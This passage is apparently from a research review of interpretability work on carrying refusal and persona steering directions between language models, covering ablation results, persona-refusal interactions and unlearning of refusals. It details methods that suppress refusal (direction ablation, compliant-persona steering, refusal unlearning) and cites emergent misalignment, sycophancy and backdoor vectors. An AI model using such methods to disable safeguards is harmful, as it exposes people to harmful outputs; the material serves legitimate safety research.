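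The experiment shows that a large behavioural effect in the target model isn't enough to establish a shared feature. It doesn't rule out a feature common to all four models, because Syed fitted each map on the same 115 prompts, far fewer than the number of dimensions, and a better map might reveal one.

### Refusal directions across a hundred pairs

Refusal directions have since passed a much stronger test. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, November 2026) transferred them between eleven chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts, so it was used only as a source, which left 100 ordered pairs.

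They computed a difference in means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts in the source model, mapped it, and added it to the target while the target answered harmless prompts. If $E$ is the refusal rate that results, recovery is

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_{\text{none}}}{E_{\text{own}} - E_{\text{none}}},$$

so a carried direction that works as well as the target's own scores 100%. For ablation, $E$ is the drop in refusals of harmful prompts. The researchers varied the texts they used to fit the map.

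| Texts used to fit the map | Recovery when added | Recovery when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems only | 2% | 4% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 71% |
| Ordinary questions, plus harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets | 88% | 78% |
| Ordinary questions, plus harmful and harmless prompts | 102% | 82% |
| Control: random source direction, mapped with ordinary questions | 0% | 2% |
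| Control: random direction in the target | 1% | −1% |

This result differs from Syed's mainly in its controls. Random vectors hardly ever make a model refuse a harmless request, because a refusal is a specific kind of answer, whereas many disturbances can stop a model from writing stray code. When the researchers ablated a direction carried over from another model, Llama Guard 3 classified 33 to 54% of the answers to harmful prompts as unsafe, depending on the map. It classified 53% as unsafe when they ablated the target's own direction, and 6 to 8% when they ablated a random direction or none.

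Sixteen harmful and sixteen harmless prompts were enough to raise average recovery to 102%, although the worst of 500 runs recovered only 44%. Model family and size made little difference once the map was fitted on such prompts. A direction carried from the 1-billion-parameter Llama to the 70-billion one recovered 101%, and one carried the other way recovered 96%. Ablation recovered less because it removes one direction, measured at one depth, from every layer. With a separate map and direction for each layer, ablation recovered 101% of what the target model's own layer-by-layer directions achieved.

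Armstrong and colleagues explain the differences between maps by coverage, meaning how far the fitting texts vary along the direction in question. It follows from the shrinkage that ridge regression causes. For a source direction $\delta$, they define the coverage score

$$c = \frac{\|\delta\,(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top X\|}{\|\delta\|},$$

which is near 1 if the texts vary strongly along $\delta$ and near 0 if they hardly vary. Runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the refusal effect on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%. But for maps fitted on ordinary questions, the score did not predict which pairs of models did better than others. It measures whether the map has seen the right texts, not how well two models correspond.

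The range of subjects in the fitting data also explains earlier reports that maps fail outside the subject they were fitted on. A map fitted on one of nine subjects explained 48% of the variance on new prompts from that subject, but did worse on the other eight than guessing the average activation. A single map fitted on all nine subjects did about as well as each specialised map did on its own subject.

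### What a well-fitted map already contains

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the transfer of refusal directions shows that the mechanism corresponds across models. The figure of 102% doesn't support this, because a good map would produce it almost automatically. Suppose the map predicts the target's activations accurately on harmful and harmless prompts. Averaging over each group and subtracting gives

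$$\bar y_{\text{harmful}} - \bar y_{\text{harmless}} \approx (\bar x_{\text{harmful}} - \bar x_{\text{harmless}})\,W.$$

The left side is the target's own refusal direction, and the right side is the source's direction after mapping. If the map is accurate, the two must agree, however the source model uses its own direction. The source only has to represent harmful and harmless prompts differently enough for the regression to separate them. A model that never refuses could meet this requirement, and Mistral-7B, which rarely refuses, was among the sources that averaged 102%.

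The researchers found that a direction built in the target from the same 32 prompts recovers 97%, so carrying one over from another model saves no work. They see the transfer as valuable for its evidence about mechanisms. A useful test would be to carry the direction from a source that can't refuse, such as a model without chat training or one that only classifies text. If that direction also recovered about 100%, the result would reflect the prompts and the map, not a shared way of refusing. The researchers tried four models without chat training, but only with directions for correct answers and for sentiment.

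The recovery of 54% is lower but more informative, because that map came from ordinary questions. It partly carries over to the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, and it does not help unrelated directions. This is good evidence for the third claim about recurrence, that a mapped vector works better in another family than controls do, although the 95% interval is wide, from 37 to 70%. The evidence also concerns only a readout. Armstrong and colleagues did not examine which attention heads or MLPs write the direction in any model, and they acknowledge that circuits remain untested.

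They did not carry misalignment directions either. Their experiment differs from Syed's in behaviour, layer, number of texts and method of choosing the steering strength, so it can't show which of these caused the different results. Repeating it with models trained on bad advice would be more informative than another comparison based on stray code.

### Detecting a concept and changing it

In a November 2026 study, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for detecting a concept is often not the best for changing it. They carried both kinds of direction between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested truthfulness, sentiment and "unknown" (whether the model can answer a question), but not refusal or misalignment.

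The directions they compared within each model have the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class, which describes how much examples of the same class differ from one another. For very large $\lambda$, the formula gives the difference in means. For small $\lambda$, it gives less weight to axes along which examples of one class vary a lot, because those axes make a detector unreliable.

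In a two-dimensional example, the class means differ by $\Delta\mu = (2, 1)$. Within each class, the variance is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Along $\Delta\mu$, the classes are only a quarter of a standard deviation apart. The best detector is $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = (0.02, 1)$, which gives little weight to the noisy first axis and separates the classes by a full standard deviation. But its cosine with $\Delta\mu$ is only 0.47. If the model's behaviour responds to movement along $\Delta\mu$, a push along the detector has less than half the effect of an equally long push along $\Delta\mu$.

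The experiments mostly support this account. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best detector was. For sentiment, however, the best detector steered about as strongly as the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker attribute most of this exception to their use of different texts for detection and steering.

The two uses also need different maps. A steering direction is a change in activation, so it goes forward from source to target. A detector turns an activation into a score. If $M$ is the reverse map, so that $h_{\text{source}} \approx M h_{\text{target}} + b$, then

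$$w^\top h_{\text{source}} \approx (M^\top w)^\top h_{\text{target}} + w^\top b,$$

and $M^\top w$ is the corresponding detector in the target.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps on 12,800 texts unrelated to the concepts. For truthfulness and sentiment, carried detectors kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own detectors, while carried steering directions kept 44 to 93% of the effect of the target model's own directions. Steering kept the smaller share in 11 of 12 cases, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The detectors' scores were also close to the maximum, which hides some of their losses. On a scale without that ceiling, the detectors kept 65 to 79%, more than steering did in nine of the 12 cases.

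Some of the steering loss may come from the maps, which explained 48 to 70% of the variance on neutral texts but only 13 to 47% on texts about the concepts. Armstrong and colleagues' account of coverage predicts such a loss.

"Unknown" directions carried from another model family had 30 to 79% of the effect of the target model's own direction on uncertain wrong answers. Random directions in the same three models had 6 to 30% of that effect. The weakest carried direction may therefore have done no better than a random one, but most were clearly better.

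The same caution applies to refusal. A detector of harmful prompts that works in five families would show that all five represent harm in a way that a linear map can match, but moving the target model's activations along the matching direction might still not make it refuse.

### Other transfer experiments

Several earlier studies carried vectors between models with encouraging results, but most lack the comparisons that changed the interpretation of Syed's results. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained two maps at once, one in each direction, and penalised them for failing to undo each other. Model stitching means running the first part of one model, mapping its activations, and finishing the computation in another model. They also carried vectors for answering in a given language between the 2-billion and 9-billion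 versions of Gemma 2. These vectors worked nearly as well as the target model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others. The researchers compared them with no steering but not with random vectors. Each pair of models came from one family (Pythia, GPT-2 or Gemma 2), and the researchers left transfer between families to later work.

In 2025, Oozeer and colleagues transferred steering vectors for refusal and for removing a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger phrase) between models of up to 3 billion parameters. Armstrong and colleagues note that the maps used for the transfer were learned from each task's own data. Such a map can learn the target model's contrast directly, so the objection to the 102% figure applies here too.

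Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a map between two models without running either on any text. They matched 100,000 tokens between the models and used only the unembedding vectors, which convert the final activation into a score for each token. The map transferred vectors for refusal, sycophancy and other traits from smaller Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter model, where most had effects similar to the original vectors. Lee and colleagues measured these effects by which of two fixed answers the model chose. They did not test random vectors, and this study also covered only transfers within a model family.

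Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, did cross families, from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-8B. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, so that each shared feature $i$ has one vector $d_i^A$ in the first model and a partner $d_i^B$ in the second. To translate a vector $v^A$, they took the features most similar to it and averaged their partners, weighted by the similarity:

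$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i c_i}, \qquad c_i = \cos(v^A, d_i^A).$$

They translated Llama's persona vectors for evil, hallucination and sycophancy, which they had derived without the crosscoder. In sample conversations, the translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter users much as the original did in Llama. As Syed points out, they did not test random or orthogonal vectors. A random vector would be less likely to produce flattery than the absence of stray code, because flattery is a more specific outcome. But a few matching conversations don't show how often the translation works.

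Some features found with the same crosscoder method did not carry over. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and identified a feature in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made the model refuse even a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds. When they transferred the feature to the DeepSeek model through a separately fitted linear map, it had no similar effect. At least one kind of refusal therefore seems to be specific to one model, although they caution that their test of exclusivity is only a proxy.

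Agarwal's 2026 study covered all 20 ordered pairs of five models. According to the summary in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), steering with a translated direction succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the target model's own direction and 65.7% for the baseline. The difference between the translated and own directions was not statistically significant. The target's own direction beat the baseline by only 2.3 percentage points, so there was little effect to transfer.

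One negative result is also hard to interpret. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) studied LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked words over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. Ablating its refusal direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 97% to zero, but ablating the same vector in Llama-3-8B did not measurably change refusal. They conclude that the representation of safety depends on the architecture. However, they describe applying the vector directly, without a map between the two models. Since each model's coordinates are largely arbitrary, a vector moved this way should behave like a random one even if both models refuse in exactly the same way. The experiment is more useful as a control showing that ablating an unrelated vector leaves Llama's refusals intact.

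### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives a general reason to expect some transfer between families. It holds that as models grow, they converge on the same statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data or on images instead of text. The hypothesis predicts that two things close together in one model's representation are close together in another's, but not that their coordinates match.

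Most tests of the hypothesis compare activations. In November 2026, Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, asked whether models also agree on how changes to their activations affect the output. For each word $t$, they computed

$$v_t = J^\top u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the word's unembedding vector and $J$ is the average effect of a small change at a given layer on the final layer. The vector $v_t$ points in the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word.

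The pattern of similarities between these word vectors agreed well across the late layers of 23 language models from five families. The agreement was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.002 when the researchers shuffled the words. The unembedding vectors, used in the last step of the computation, gave 0.64 on their own, so much of the agreement is present without the intermediate layers.

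Murphy and Brostow then fitted a single rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to carry the vectors of 300 other words. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they compared the carried vectors' effects on other words with those of the target model's own vectors. In late layers, the rank correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for the best linear map, while a rotation fitted on mismatched words gave no positive correlation. They also carried word vectors into a model that describes images. When they added the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" vectors to one half of a picture of two dogs, the model described an elephant in that half.

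With these controls, the study is strong evidence that models from different families share directions for ordinary words. McCann's finding about rotations came from copies of one small model, and this study extends it to models with different designs and training data. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that maps fitted on one kind of text carried over little of a direction that depends on another kind, even though the similarity patterns of their eleven models agreed at 0.84. They describe the convergence as agreement within the regions that a map was fitted on.

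The hypothesis fits refusal less naturally than it fits elephants and dogs. Whether a request is dangerous is partly a fact about the world, and models that learn from similar text may well represent it in similar ways. But developers train in the policy for when to decline, so two models could converge completely on what is harmful and still refuse under different rules, like the toy models that respond to topic and to intent.

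The results for single words also suggest that a transferred refusal direction might work partly by promoting words such as "sorry" and "cannot". Refusals tend to begin with the same few words, and Lee and colleagues transferred a refusal vector using a map built from unembedding vectors alone. Such a direction could transfer even between models that detect harmful requests differently, as long as they represent vocabulary similarly. Researchers could test this explanation by removing the direction's components along the vectors for typical refusal words and measuring how much refusal it still causes.

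## How persona directions affect refusal

Refusal directions and misaligned-persona directions both recur across models. These are separate findings only if the two kinds of direction measure different things. The behaviours can occur separately, since even a model never trained to refuse can become emergently misaligned. But in a model that has both directions, one may influence the other.

Persona and refusal directions could share a cause early in the computation, such as the model's assessment of the request. A persona could instead act late, stopping an existing refusal signal from affecting the answer. Or the two could be unrelated until the final layers, where they have opposing effects on the first words of the reply. Steering towards a persona could reduce refusal in all three cases, so a drop in refusals doesn't show which explanation is right.

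### Early evidence from user personas

In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied the user's persona, meaning what the model takes the user to be like. They built vectors for traits such as selfishness and altruism in Llama 2 13B and tested them on 100 requests, most harmful but worded to seem less so. The model normally answered 39% of the requests. Subtracting the "selfish user" vector raised this to 52%, while subtracting a refusal vector raised it only to 42%.

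The refusal vector came from yes-or-no questions about whether to respond and was much weaker than the direction Arditi and colleagues found in Llama-3 8B by contrasting harmful and harmless requests. The comparison therefore doesn't show that personas control refusal better than refusal directions do.

The selfish-user vector had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the refusal vector, but the question format inflated this figure. Vectors built from questions with the same answer resembled each other regardless of topic. Even the vectors for refusing and complying, which should be opposites, were very similar in early layers.

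To see why the persona vectors worked, Ghandeharioun and colleagues copied steered activations into a new prompt that asked the model to explain the user's motives. When they subtracted the selfish-user vector, the model described innocent motives. For example, it explained a request for misinformation as a thought experiment to encourage critical thinking. This suggests that a persona can change how the model interprets a request before it decides whether to refuse. However, the copied activations still contained the steering vector, which may partly explain the innocent descriptions.

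### The assistant axis

In January 2026, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, turned from the user's persona to the model's own. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations over each role's answers. The assistant axis is the difference between the average activation $\bar h_{\text{default}}$, when the model answers as itself, and the mean of the $R$ role vectors $\bar h_r$:

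$$v_A = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar h_r.$$

This axis lies close to the main direction in which the roles differ. Because the models' coordinates are unrelated, Lu and colleagues compared that main direction between families by measuring how closely each role aligns with it in each model. These alignments correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models, with roles such as reviewer and consultant at one end and bard and ghost at the other. This is good evidence that the models share a common readout of how assistant-like a character is. However, Gemma's third direction of variation had almost nothing in common with those of the other two models.

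The axis affects how harmful a model's answers are more than how often it refuses. Prompts that assigned the models a harmful character produced harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant greatly reduced this rate but increased refusals only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model gave harmless advice. For instance, when asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, Llama suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of vandalism.

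Lu and colleagues also tried an intervention that acts only when the model drifts too far from the Assistant. It sets a minimum $\tau$ for the projection of each activation $h$ onto the axis, here scaled to unit length:

$$h' = h - v_A \min(\langle h, v_A\rangle - \tau,\; 0).$$

The intervention changes nothing if the projection is already above $\tau$. It cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without reducing their overall performance on four ability tests.

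The further a role moved the model from the Assistant, the more often the model gave harmful answers on the next turn, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). A role can be far from the Assistant without being malicious. For example, "angel" and "demon" are about equally far away, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

### A compliant persona that suppresses refusal

In June 2026, Zhong and Li tested the relation between persona and refusal more directly in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They built a "compliant persona" direction in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by taking the difference between activations under instructions to answer everything fully and activations under instructions to be evasive or refuse.

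The compliant persona direction had a cosine with the refusal direction of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the two are far from opposite. Both directions were also nearly perpendicular to the assistant axis, with cosines of 0.10 and 0.13 for the compliant persona and −0.12 and −0.06 for refusal. However, Zhong and Li measured the axis on the models' answers and the other two directions at the end of the prompt, which could make the axis look less related to them than it is.

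They then steered both models towards the compliant persona on 313 harmful requests.

| Intervention | Refusals in Llama | Refusals in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added earlier | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added later | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona added, then removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
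| Persona added, then removed slightly later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, random direction removed slightly later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes the refusal signal but the persona then stops it from being expressed. Adding the refusal direction later restored refusal, but adding it earlier did not. They reason that the earlier addition should also have worked if the persona had prevented the signal from forming.

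This conclusion follows partly from the experiment's design. The experiment added the persona in the second half of the network, where it couldn't affect what earlier layers had already computed from the prompt, so any effect on refusal had to occur in the later layers. A persona set by a prompt or by fine-tuning could act from the first layers onward.

Removing the persona direction at the layer where it was added almost cancels the intervention, so the recovery to 96.8% would occur whatever explains the effect. Removing a random direction leaves the added persona in place, so it should fail under any explanation too. The recovery to 85.9% is more informative because it shows that most of the effect still depended on the persona direction slightly later in the network.

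The failure of the earlier refusal addition is also hard to interpret. In Llama, a safety classifier marked 98% of the resulting answers as unsafe, but a GPT-4o judge found almost no harmful information in them. The intervention may simply have disrupted the model's answers.

Zhong and Li also argue that the low cosines rule out direct cancellation, but this depends on the length of the persona vector they add. With a cosine of −0.18, a vector about 5.6 times as long as the usual gap between harmful and harmless prompts would erase that gap. Zhong and Li don't report the size of the gap. They could test for cancellation by adding only the part of the persona vector perpendicular to the refusal direction.

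Even if cancellation isn't the explanation, the compliant-persona direction may be another refusal direction. Half of the instructions used to build it tell the model to withhold information or refuse, while the usual refusal direction partly reflects harmful content. Earlier work found several directions that control refusal, some perpendicular to one another. Zhong and Li also built directions for eight other traits, including evil and callousness, but tested their effects on the tone and coherence of answers, not on refusal. An evil direction built without any mention of answering or refusing would better test whether misaligned personas suppress refusal.

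Fewer refusals did not always mean more harmful answers. When Llama was steered, 42% of its answers counted as harmful and 56% as "degenerate", meaning they neither refused nor seemed harmful. Zhong and Li describe degenerate answers as typically incoherent or off-topic. But the label probably includes some sensible answers, because 26% of Qwen's answers received it without steering, and both steered models answered 50 harmless questions coherently.

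Zhong and Li acknowledge that they tested only two small models and did not identify the attention heads or MLPs through which the persona acts.

### Different personas, different geometry

The cosine similarity between persona and refusal directions can differ in sign between studies. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) defined a persona direction as what a role-play instruction adds to the activations on a harmful prompt. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was between 0.52 and 0.76 in the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Zhong and Li had found a value of −0.18 for the same Llama model.

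The two persona directions come from different prompts. A role-play instruction designed to bypass refusal may look harmful to the model, which would move activations towards the refusal direction even if the model complies. Where the directions are measured also matters. When Bosco and Srinivasan measured both directions in the output of attention, before it joins the residual stream, the cosines were between −0.11 and 0.17. In three models that use other designs instead of attention, they were between −0.30 and −0.49.

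*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) studied a Qwen2.5-7B model with emergent misalignment from training on risky financial advice, and compared its main misalignment feature with two persona directions. The feature's cosine similarity was 0.171 with a toxic persona and 0.175 with a refusal persona. Both similarities are weak, and chance similarity between directions in real activations can be around 0.1. These results are not evidence that harmful training mainly moves a model away from refusing.

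### Training a model not to refuse

If refusal and misalignment had the same cause, removing refusal in one area might also make a model misaligned elsewhere. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) report such an effect in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected each model's refusals in one area and trained the model to make those refusals less likely, without showing it any harmful answers. They did this separately for cybersecurity and for a category called safety, then measured refusal in seven areas.

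| Area tested | Mistral: original | After cybersecurity | After safety | Qwen: original | After cybersecurity | After safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% | 93% | 10% | 13% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 37% | 98% | 91% | 18% |
| Bias | 97% | 95% | 40% | 100% | 95% | 62% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Medical and legal | 46% | 40% | 17% | 42% | 42% | 33% |
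| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 10% | 32% | 32% | 25% |
| Sensitive content | 23% | 24% | 17% | 35% | 25% | 7% |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals affected few other areas, while unlearning safety refusals had broad effects. In Mistral, unlearning safety refusals reduced cybersecurity refusals by about 57 percentage points, as much as it reduced safety refusals. However, the safety category may itself be fairly broad, because its prompts came from several general collections of harmful requests.

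Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusal. They did not test whether the models volunteered harmful advice or expressed hostile views when asked ordinary questions, as emergently misaligned models do. Betley and colleagues had already found that a model trained to comply with harmful requests was not broadly misaligned. Mushtaq and colleagues' results therefore show that a loss of refusal can spread to other areas. A shared refusal signal would explain this spread without any change of persona.

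Refusal rates in different areas can also change partly independently. When Mushtaq and colleagues added examples of refusals from the other areas to the safety training, Mistral's cybersecurity refusals rose from 10% to 70%, but its safety refusals rose only from 37% to 41%. Refusals about bias recovered only to 57%.

Before unlearning, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to activations for safety prompts, while the safety direction overlapped with all the other areas. These overlaps match how far each effect spread, but two training areas are too few to show that overlap predicts spread.

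### Where the two might meet

Training a model to be harmful could weaken refusal by eroding something that good behaviour in general depends on. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that chat training creates or strengthens directions that govern refusal, truthfulness and toxicity, and that narrow fine-tuning suppresses or reverses them. Drake and Eberstadt point out that suppressing or reversing these directions can look the same as strengthening a harmful persona in a model's behaviour, although the two should move activations differently.

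Vetter and colleagues found that features for refusal and the assistant's identity fell while role-play and jailbreak features rose, which fits both accounts. But Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model still refused most explicit harmful requests, so erosion can't have removed much of its refusal.

A more specific possible shared cause is how favourably the model evaluates a task. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of tasks and found a direction that predicts their preferences. In Gemma-3-27B, harmless tasks normally scored higher than harmful ones on this "preference vector", but the order reversed when a prompt gave the model an evil persona. Steering along the vector made Gemma comply with many harmful requests it had refused, and steering the other way made it refuse some harmless ones.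 Steering along the vector also sometimes made Gemma turn down a task as beneath it, which suggests that the vector is not just another refusal direction.

An evil persona could therefore weaken refusal by increasing the model's preference for harmful tasks. But the reversal appeared only after Gemma had read a completed answer. At the end of the user's request, before the model had refused or complied, the gap between harmless and harmful tasks shrank but did not reverse. Gilg and colleagues also couldn't steer a larger Qwen model's choices in the same way. In that model, a preference direction from the normal assistant barely predicted the preferences of a copy fine-tuned to be sadistic.

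A simple late gate also does not easily explain the effects of ordinary persona prompts. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that, at first, models given a persona follow more harmful requests but also refuse more harmless ones. A gate that only blocked refusal would reduce refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The persona seems to make the model worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or to change what it considers acceptable.

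Zhao, Huang and colleagues' work on harmfulness is also evidence against a late gate as the usual explanation. When their models answered harmful requests without steering, the refusal signal was apparently already weak by the end of the prompt, though they weren't testing persona prompts specifically.

The evidence suggests that persona and refusal interact before the output as well as at it. Steering towards the Assistant changes harmful advice into harmless advice, usually without a refusal, so a persona affects much more than the opening words. Zhong and Li also found that in Llama, removing the persona direction at an even later layer, though well before the last, restored refusal to only 50%. By then, much of the persona's effect had already passed into other parts of the activation.

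The evidence best supports the view that persona and refusal are separate but interact, and that a persona can affect both how a model judges a request and whether it expresses a refusal. Researchers could test which effect matters more in practice by giving a model an evil persona, through prompting or fine-tuning, and measuring the refusal signal before the late layers. A strong signal in a model that still complied would support the idea that the persona blocks the refusal from being expressed in the late layers, while a weak signal would mean that the persona had acted earlier.
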